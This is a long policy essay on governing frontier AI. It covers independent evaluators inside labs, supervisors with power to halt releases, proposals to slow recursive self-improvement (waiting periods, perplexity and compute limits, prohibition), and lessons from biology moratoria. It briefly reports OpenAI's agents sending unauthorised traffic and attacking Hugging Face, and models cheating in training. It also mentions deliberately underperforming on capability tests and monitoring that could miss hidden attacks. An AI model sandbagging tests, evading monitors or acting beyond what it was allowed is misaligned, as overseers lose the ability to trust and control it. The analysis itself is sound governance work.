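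Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still thinks the arrangement is better than nothing, and it is far more than any other laboratory had announced by then.

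METR's investigation of Anthropic's research speed, which began earlier and was separate from this arrangement, shows how valuable inside access can be and how much redactions can hide. Nobody outside the company could have learned from public information that the August report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details would have shown other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Giving a regulator access to the full text would solve much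 of this problem, because someone with authority could then act on the secrets without making them public.

When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, OpenAI had only promised a similar one, although it had let one person from METR and another from Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking its monitoring system. OpenAI had also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, though the researchers said their main conclusions survived. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent reviews, broad access and protection from retaliation by the companies. They want rules because a company can currently withdraw everything it has granted.

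### Giving someone the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues think that Anthropic's comparison with banks leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor. The supervisor can question the bank, then warn it, then give it orders, and finally freeze a product or withdraw the bank's licence. METR's staff can publish a critical report, but Anthropic can ignore it.

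Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures, one of which is to turn the evaluator into a supervisor. A supervisor inside Kestrel's developer would be paid from a shared fund and could halt any action on a short, published list, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a certain capability level, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. The chief executive could not dismiss the supervisor. A contract could create the role at first, but a company can end a contract, so the role would eventually need a basis in law.

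Even a supervisor with strong powers can hesitate to use them. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI supervisor would also be tempted to send one more warning instead of stopping a model, especially if stopping it would cost the company billions.

Another measure is to name the person who makes each important decision. Before Kestrel's release, the developer would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, what they said and who decided. The supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary that left out the names of junior staff who objected. If the decision turned out badly, reviewers would check whether the decision-maker had answered the warnings, so an executive who took a reasonable risk would have a defence.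 A record written after the decision would be of little use, because the objections in it could no longer affect the decision.

Of the measures they propose, Rosenbacke and colleagues give most weight to publishing how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A supervisor or a named decision-maker can do little if the next model arrives before anyone has examined the last one. Suppose one model took six months to build and ten weeks to check, and its successor took four months to build and five months to check. The developer could then start training a third model before anyone had finished examining the second. They call such unfinished work "review debt", and they want developers to say in advance which checks must be complete before the next step.

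The two times would not show that a model is safe, since a long review can still be a bad one. The company could also change either time by changing when it starts counting, so the supervisor should keep the records. Still, delays in checking are a problem. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company did not understand what it meant until July.

A company could publish its decision records and checking times now, without anyone's permission, and this would reveal little that helps competitors. But it would be much weaker than a law, because a company could name the person responsible for a terrible decision and still go ahead with it.

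### Rules written by the companies they regulate

Hot Air argues that Anthropic's plan would put its friends in charge of its competitors, because many AI safety organisations share funders, staff and personal ties with the company. The overlap is a legitimate concern, since few people have the skills to evaluate frontier models and many of them know one another. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it does accept free use of the companies' models. But it has published harsh reviews of Anthropic's work, so it is hard to believe that it simply does what Anthropic wants. It would help if evaluators had to disclose their finances and wait before taking a job at a company they had reviewed, and if someone other than the developer chose them.

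Le Pogam worries that Amodei says a lot about how to control AI but doesn't say how to control the officials who could switch it off. This criticism is unfair to Anthropic's June framework, which proposes court enforcement, equal treatment of developers and quick appeals. These protections might instead leave the agency too weak to stop Anthropic.

Other critics think Anthropic is asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). thezvi thinks mandatory testing is worth trying but worries that it might be ineffective. The major laboratories already test their models before release, and thezvi wants Anthropic to explain how a law could make the tests effective.

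Anthropic's lobbying is a better guide to its intentions than its essays. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI believes the company lobbies for minimal oversight. In June Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. Its draft bill, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws, and in November Amodei said states should be free to go further in most areas. OpenAI's rival proposal relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives the government no specific role. To find out whether either company would accept a regulator that can refuse to approve its next model, legislators should ask for the exact wording of the clause granting that power.

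## Can the speed of AI development itself be limited?

A law that lets officials refuse Kestrel's release would not stop its developer from building the next model as fast as it can. A refusal might even speed that work up, because chips that would have served Kestrel's customers could run experiments instead.

Kestrel can also help with that work before anyone outside the company has heard of it. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI has put its GPT-6.2 Astra model in the "high" category for self-improvement, Diario TI reports. If Kestrel makes its developer's researchers more productive, they finish its successor sooner, and that model makes them more productive still. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people might be more likely to lose control of AI once it can build its own successors.

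According to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*, Amodei thinks another six to 12 months of progress could produce agents able to take over huge numbers of computers across the internet. He thinks researchers could use even an extra year or two to understand AI better and develop safeguards.

There are five main proposals for slowing development:

| Proposal | What someone would measure | Who would enforce it | An easy way around it |
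|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Days since a model finished training | A government agency | Carry on with the previous model |
| Capability threshold | Test results, or how well a model predicts text | An agency, or the companies together | Do badly on the test on purpose |
| Computing limit | Calculations per training run, or chips used for research | An agency that inspects data centres | Find more efficient methods |
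| Moving resources | How risky automated research has become | The government, through incentives | Call risky research safety work |
| Prohibition | Whether scientists and the public accept the technology | Governments | Build it in secret or abroad |

President Trump, who could veto any binding limits, has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

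### A waiting period

Amodei's fourth principle for legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He points out that AI companies have used models for years to write code for filtering data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. It is hard to say how far such use can go before it becomes dangerous, so he would set a waiting period instead. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

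Safety work would be exempt, so researchers could spend those days studying the new model and using it to improve safeguards. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

To see how this might work, suppose each model is twice as capable as the last and takes b days to build with the last one's help. If the developer must also wait w days before it can use each new model, capability grows in a year by a factor of

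2^(365/(b + w))

| Waiting period | Growth if building takes 120 days | Growth if building takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 times | 4,600 times |
| 14 days | 6.6 times | 310 times |
| 60 days | 4.1 times | 17 times |
| 90 days | 3.3 times | 8.2 times |

A 60-day wait halves the yearly growth when building takes 120 days. It reduces growth far more when AI has cut the building time to 30 days, because the developer can shorten its own work but not the wait. The best argument for the proposal is that it slows development fairly little while AI is only a helpful assistant, and most in the runaway case that people fear.

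But the formula unrealistically assumes that the developer does nothing during the wait. Its staff would start on the successor immediately, using the model that came before Kestrel. Suppose they work half as fast with that older model as they would with Kestrel. In 60 days they would finish what would have taken 30 days with Kestrel, so the successor would take 150 days instead of 180, and capability would grow 5.4-fold in a year instead of 4.1-fold. If the older model were nearly as good as Kestrel at research, the wait would barely delay the successor.

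Lifland has estimated the effect with a more detailed model of AI progress. If the 60-to-90-day wait took effect in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland considers both figures very uncertain, but they are far below the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The agency's power to extend the wait is therefore more important than the wait's initial length.

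The developer could also evade the wait without breaking the rule. It could improve its models in many small steps, none "significantly" more capable than the last. It could use an unfinished version of Kestrel for research while training continued, unless the law covered those versions too. Or it could abuse the exemption for safety research, since a lot of that research also improves capability. For example, if Kestrel worked out why some training runs produce models that cheat, its developer would get both more honest models and better training runs. An embedded evaluator could check what Kestrel had been working on, but would often have to judge what the work was for.

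Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Lifland thinks that keeping this up while AI research becomes automated would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, and that practising the technique is useful in itself. Häggström (2026) is much less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If dangerously capable AI is six generations away, as he supposes, waiting 14 days per generation adds only 84 days, even if no work overlaps with the waiting.

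Anthropic has also avoided promising investors that it will slow down. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company's prospectus said that the call to pace frontier AI development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### Limits on capability

Amodei's fifth principle would stop companies from training or using models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. A qualified agency, such as CAISI, would set the levels, and Amodei has not proposed any numbers. These limits would resemble the thresholds that companies have written for themselves since 2023, except that a company could not drop them when a competitor caught up.

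Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* suggests a narrower limit: Congress could require companies to protect their model weights from Chinese spies before training more powerful models. Inspectors could check this security more easily than whether a model is safe. Wiblin also thinks nobody in Congress is happy with the present security.

OpenAI would rather have the companies agree on limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it became too much smarter than they are. They want to cap AI capability and raise the cap as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Before crossing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor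 what its models were doing.

The measure they favour is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicts a text it has not seen before:

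perplexity = exp[−(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)]

T is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text contains three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, which means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

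The expression in square brackets is the log-perplexity, about 1.39 in this example. Pre-training consists of reducing this number. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that it also determines how little storage the text needs, since someone with the same model only has to record what the model failed to predict. This is why Pachocki calls a language model a compressor.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became very good at hacking and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. (If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.70 means that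 the model is about as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss.)

He suggests that companies agree not to pass a certain limit until they can understand and monitor AI much better. One possible condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to list the dangers in advance, and because researchers can keep tracking perplexity for years, whereas models soon get full marks on ordinary tests. But it is hard to infer much about any particular danger from a score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a sensible place to stop and look, but we have no evidence that 0.71 is safe.

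### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

Suppose two models both assign a probability of 1/16 to "unlocked" as the next word. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The other splits it into "un" and "locked" and assigns each piece a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, even though its prediction is just as good.

Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that this would make Anthropic's models seem much closer to any fixed limit on tokens than they really were. A company could also get further below the limit simply by switching to longer tokens.

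Several OpenAI employees replied that the scores are easy to adjust. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the information by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. Both models in the example would then score half a bit per letter.

The choice of text is harder to fix. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they cannot see the internal code used as the test text. A model trained mainly on code will also do better on such a text than an equally capable model trained mainly on books. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could make this comparison only because OpenAI had given it the test text and both companies use the same tokens.

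Perplexity also fails to measure much of what makes recent models capable. Working through a problem step by step lets a model solve much harder problems, but does not make it better at predicting the next token of a fixed text. thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from post-training and longer reasoning. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress.

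Developers could also cheat on this measure. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily make a model worse at predicting text without much reducing the abilities the developer cared about. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be easier to manipulate, but agreed that limiting only pre-training isn't enough.

OpenAI has also not yet said where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit, according to Diario TI. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" and says its details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Google DeepMind researchers have pointed out that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety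 Limits*.

Still, publishing the numbers was useful even if nobody adopts a limit. Amodei called the measure a step towards a common standard of capability, but Anthropic has not published its own scores. thezvi thinks publishing them may be difficult until the quiet period after Anthropic's share sale ends on 14 December, because securities law makes new disclosures risky during that period.

Stein-Perlman also points out that under any limit on the models themselves, a developer's researchers can keep discovering better methods while it waits below the threshold. Capability could then jump suddenly when the limit rises or a spy steals those methods. He doubts that anyone could get strong evidence that it was safe to continue. Lifland agrees that officials would have to make disputed judgments, but would still rather leave them to a government than to the companies.

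### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than capability, because a regulator could check a developer's records against the chips it has bought and the electricity it uses. The EU uses training computation only to decide which developers have extra duties, whereas a limit on computation would forbid training runs above a certain size.

A fixed limit on calculations becomes less effective as developers find ways to get more from the same number. Suppose a law forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations and methods become three times as efficient every year. After three years, a developer could legally train a model that would originally have taken 27 times as many calculations as the limit allows. To prevent this, the regulator would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10²⁴, below the level at which the EU's strictest duties now begin. The law would then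 restrict many companies it was not meant to slow down. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a regulator could easily keep such criteria up to date.

AI could make the problem worse. Pachocki thinks AI might produce an avalanche of improvements to pre-training as early as 2027. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus says, speaking personally, that efficiency gains already seem to account for much of the acceleration in AI research. In that case, a limit on training runs would weaken just as AI progress sped up.

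Lifland and Stein-Perlman would both limit the computing power that a company uses for AI research as a whole. Suppose Kestrel's developer has 100,000 chips and may use only 20,000 of them for experiments and training. It would have to give up some of the experiments that lead to more efficient methods, so the limit would stay effective for longer. It could use the other 80,000 chips to serve customers, so hospitals could adopt Kestrel as quickly as before, which is an advantage over slowing releases.

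To enforce this limit, inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use, but the same chips can do both. A thousand copies of Kestrel designing its successor would look much like a thousand copies working for customers, unless inspectors could see what they were working on. The company could also rent chips through a partner and call the partner a customer.

Amodei prefers thresholds to caps on computing, though Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it has signed enormous computing contracts. The best argument for thresholds is that they reward a company for improving its safeguards, whereas a cap slows every company equally, however safe its models are. But this only works if someone can tell whether the safeguards are good enough, and the problems with METR's and Anthropic's own assessments suggest that this is still very hard. A cap on research computing would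 be cruder but would depend much less on those judgments.

### Moving effort away from the riskiest research

The Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests a milder form of pacing. Someone would first specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. The company could use those resources to make further automation safer or to help people get more out of existing AI.

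For example, Kestrel's developer might be using half of its research chips to let Kestrel redesign its own training. The government could offer to pay for some of those chips if the company instead used them to study how to monitor Kestrel or to help hospitals fix their software.

Fist and colleagues are still unsure whether pacing is worth its drawbacks, but they worry that without a plan, public anger might lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

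However, the incentives would have to be very large. Even the institute's whole proposed budget for CAISI is tiny compared with Anthropic's computing contracts. A grant of that size could pay for some good safety research, but it would not persuade a company to give up the lead. The government might also pay for work the company would have done anyway, or for ordinary research that has been relabeled. The threshold still needs a number, and the best evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from inside the companies.

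### Prohibition until people agree that it is safe

The most restrictive proposal is to forbid superintelligence until its supporters have met certain conditions. A less restrictive one came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, but no such pause followed.

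Amodei did not sign the call for a six-month pause, according to Banyan Hill. He thought a pause might do more harm than good, and he now says that studying AI's dangers with the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair objection to pausing for research, but governments could have used the six months to hire experts and write rules, which did not require a more capable model.

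The institute organised another statement in October 2025. Its signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike the signatories in 2023, they set no end date, and they did not ask for restrictions on existing AI products.

A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. A permanent ban would deny people the benefits even if researchers later solved the safety problems, so a conditional ban is easier to defend.

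A prohibition on superintelligence, permanent or temporary, is hard to enforce directly because an inspector cannot test whether a model is superintelligent until someone has built it, and by then it may be too late. So a government would have to forbid something it could measure earlier, such as very large training runs or the use of a new model for AI research. It would then face the same difficulties as it would with the weaker limits, though a very low limit would leave more room for error.

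Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until everyone had agreed on rules. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

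thezvi replies that the fear of authoritarian states is only an objection to a pause that they don't join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. thezvi also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks companies can build such systems safely, or how Anthropic would discover that he was wrong. Altman and Brockman, for their part, say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they have not proposed a ban.

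The signatories of the 2025 statement would take that judgment away from the companies and give much of it to scientists, but they did not say which scientists should count or how many would have to agree.

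## What can scientists contribute?

Scientists can influence a dangerous technology without a veto over it. They can hold back their own research, advise decision-makers, or warn the public. Biologists have done all three since the 1970s, and their experience is a fairly good guide to what AI researchers could achieve.

### Holding back their own research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. After a conference in June 1973, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll raised the problem in a letter to the journal *Science*, according to *Asilomar Conference*, an article on Encyclopedia.com.

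In April 1974 Paul Berg, who had done some of the first recombinant DNA experiments at Stanford, met seven other scientists. Their open letter, published in *Science* on 26 July, asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria a new ability to make toxins or resist antibiotics, and the other put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

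About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment might be. A laboratory could use physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and bacteria too weak to survive outside. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their grants.

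The moratorium had several advantages that would be hard to reproduce. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the letter described them precisely enough for a scientist to know whether to stop. The moratorium lasted only seven months. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique, so nobody could dismiss the letter as an attack by rivals.

There was also little money at stake yet. Berg and his fellow organisers noted in the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) that the new methods had no practical application so far. But Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976. The NIH published its guidelines two months later, and they did not bind private companies. If the scientists had written their letter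 three years later, they might have needed their investors' permission to pause their work.

The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists. The technicians who would handle the bacteria and the people who lived near the laboratories had no real say. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a board of local residents had examined them. The board allowed the work with some extra precautions.

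The guidelines turned out to be stricter than most experiments required, and the NIH began relaxing them within a few years. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. But the NIH could easily correct its excessive caution, and the guidelines let the research continue in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the rules mattered more than the pause.

### When scientists disagree about stopping

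Influenza researchers found it much harder to agree. In 2011 Dutch and American teams altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives a virus new abilities so that scientists can study them. The researchers voluntarily paused their work for a year, but the argument continued after they resumed. In 2014 rival groups of scientists signed opposing statements about whether such experiments were worth the risk.

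That October, after accidents with dangerous germs at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest projects. The rules took more than three years to produce, compared with less than two for recombinant DNA, and scientists still disagreed about the experiments. The pause applied only to federal funding, so privately funded or foreign laboratories could carry on.

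Scientists acted far earlier on mirror-image bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to build one and funders not to pay for it unless compelling new evidence showed that it would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that work.

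Scientists warned about mirror bacteria when building one was probably at least ten years away. According to Collingridge's dilemma, a technology is easy to change at that stage, but its effects are hard to foresee. The scientists could act without foreseeing every effect because they had good reasons to think that one outcome could be catastrophic, and society would lose very little by giving up the bacterium. Their warning did not extend to the more useful research on individual mirror molecules, some of which might become medicines.

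AI researchers tried something similar in January 2017, when many of them met at Asilomar and endorsed 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But no funder could withhold a grant from a company that ignored that principle. The engineers who build Kestrel also have less power than Berg had, because he could cancel his own experiment. If one of them refuses to work on Kestrel's successor, their employer will give the job to somebody else.

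Restraint is more likely to succeed when it is specific, requires little sacrifice and starts early, as with mirror bacteria. For example, researchers could agree not to train models to reason in a form that people can't read. Companies would give up relatively little today, and evaluators could check whether they were complying. In a few years, models that reason this way might be so much better than the alternatives that nobody would agree to forgo them.

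### Panels that advise but do not recommend

Two large international panels already advise governments on AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. He also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
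|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2023 summit in Britain | A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Authors | The chair and a team of more than 30 writers | 40 members with three-year terms |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members, but do not review the findings |
| Role of companies | Comment on drafts | Members may work in the private sector but must disclose their interests |
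| Subject | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

Bengio and colleagues had full control over the content of the *International AI Safety Report*. It lists no writer from a frontier developer, although Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. The senior advisers disagree about a lot. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to spread slowly like earlier technologies. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to a separate advisory panel. The published list includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

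The UN panel has more formal rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires members to keep disclosing any conflicts of interest and allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The United States still objected to what it called the "nontransparent way" of choosing members and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

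Neither panel may tell governments what to do. If Kestrel's monitoring missed most attempts to hide an attack, a panel could report this and describe how other industries handle similar failures, but it could not advise a minister to block the release. This makes it easier for countries with opposing policies to accept the same evidence, but it also makes the evidence easy to ignore. The experts who reviewed mitochondrial donation for Britain's fertility regulator were more useful in this respect. The regulator asked them about one technique, and they recommended "cautious adoption" for a particular group of patients. An AI regulator could ask a panel equally specific questions.

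The UN panel is supposed to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The 2025 statement made scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe a condition for developing it. If the panel announced that this condition had been met, it would in effect be making a recommendation, even though deciding whether scientists agree might seem a natural part of its role.

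### Advice within two months

The UN panel has shown that scientists can advise quickly. It published its first brief, on the attack by OpenAI's agents, on 21 September 2026, just over two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and less than four weeks after METR published its investigation. By comparison, the US Office of Technology Assessment sometimes needed 18 months for a study.

The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, combines the companies' disclosures and METR's findings with wider research on how training can give models goals their developers did not intend. The panel pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that decision-makers could adapt, but it makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely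 a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

The press release is more dramatic. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) draws the immediate lesson that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is hardly a new problem. But the panel also wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A single incident is weak evidence for such a general claim, though the panel also drew on other research. It published the brief quickly, as an unedited advance version, which is sensible as long as readers expect corrections.

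Even this was too slow to inform OpenAI's decision to restart its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The panel could help governments write rules for the next incident, but it would need access to the companies' systems to advise on decisions as companies make them.

### The warning from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than people's understanding of it. They wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask anyone to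 slow down yet.

The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. A week later it had more than 1,300. Of the first-day signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. A recruiter and a content producer also signed, so not all were scientists. 267 people withheld their names, perhaps because they worried about their careers.

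The signatories agreed on much less than their number suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noticed this in the comments that 70 of them left:

- David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think progress was dangerously fast yet, but wanted the option of slowing it.
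- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately.
- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI developer, feared that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in too few hands.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". This may be true of most of them, but Clyde's comment comes close to asking for one. The statement's vague wording attracted more signatures and let politicians read their own policies into it. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), a US congressman endorsed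 the statement while calling for mandatory rules, although the signatories had asked only for the means to slow down.

Some individuals gave much blunter warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the statement, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who tests the alignment of Anthropic's models and stayed at the company, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that these people are not outside critics.

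### How far to trust the experts

An employee with shares in an AI company can gain from a warning, because it makes the product sound powerful and the resulting rules might burden competitors more. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the statement did not come only from worried staff. Signing it also did not require anyone to give anything up. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity, though a sincere expert can still be wrong.

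Outside scientists have interests too. Bengio co-leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and may benefit if governments take the danger seriously. He also has a role in both international panels, so the panels' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups would be.

But excluding people with a stake in AI would exclude much of the evidence. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote beside his signature that models were doing more of his team's work every month, including designing experiments and analysing the results. Nobody outside the company could have seen this without its permission.

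Insiders can also overlook evidence available to them, as OpenAI's engineers did with their agents' unauthorised traffic. Outsiders who had seen it might have asked better questions, so there is good reason to give independent scientists access to the evidence as well as listening to the people who produced it.

More evidence will not necessarily produce agreement. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, found that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The incidents of 2026 made it harder to defend the view that loss of control is implausible, but they did not show how often more capable models would escape or how much harm they would do.

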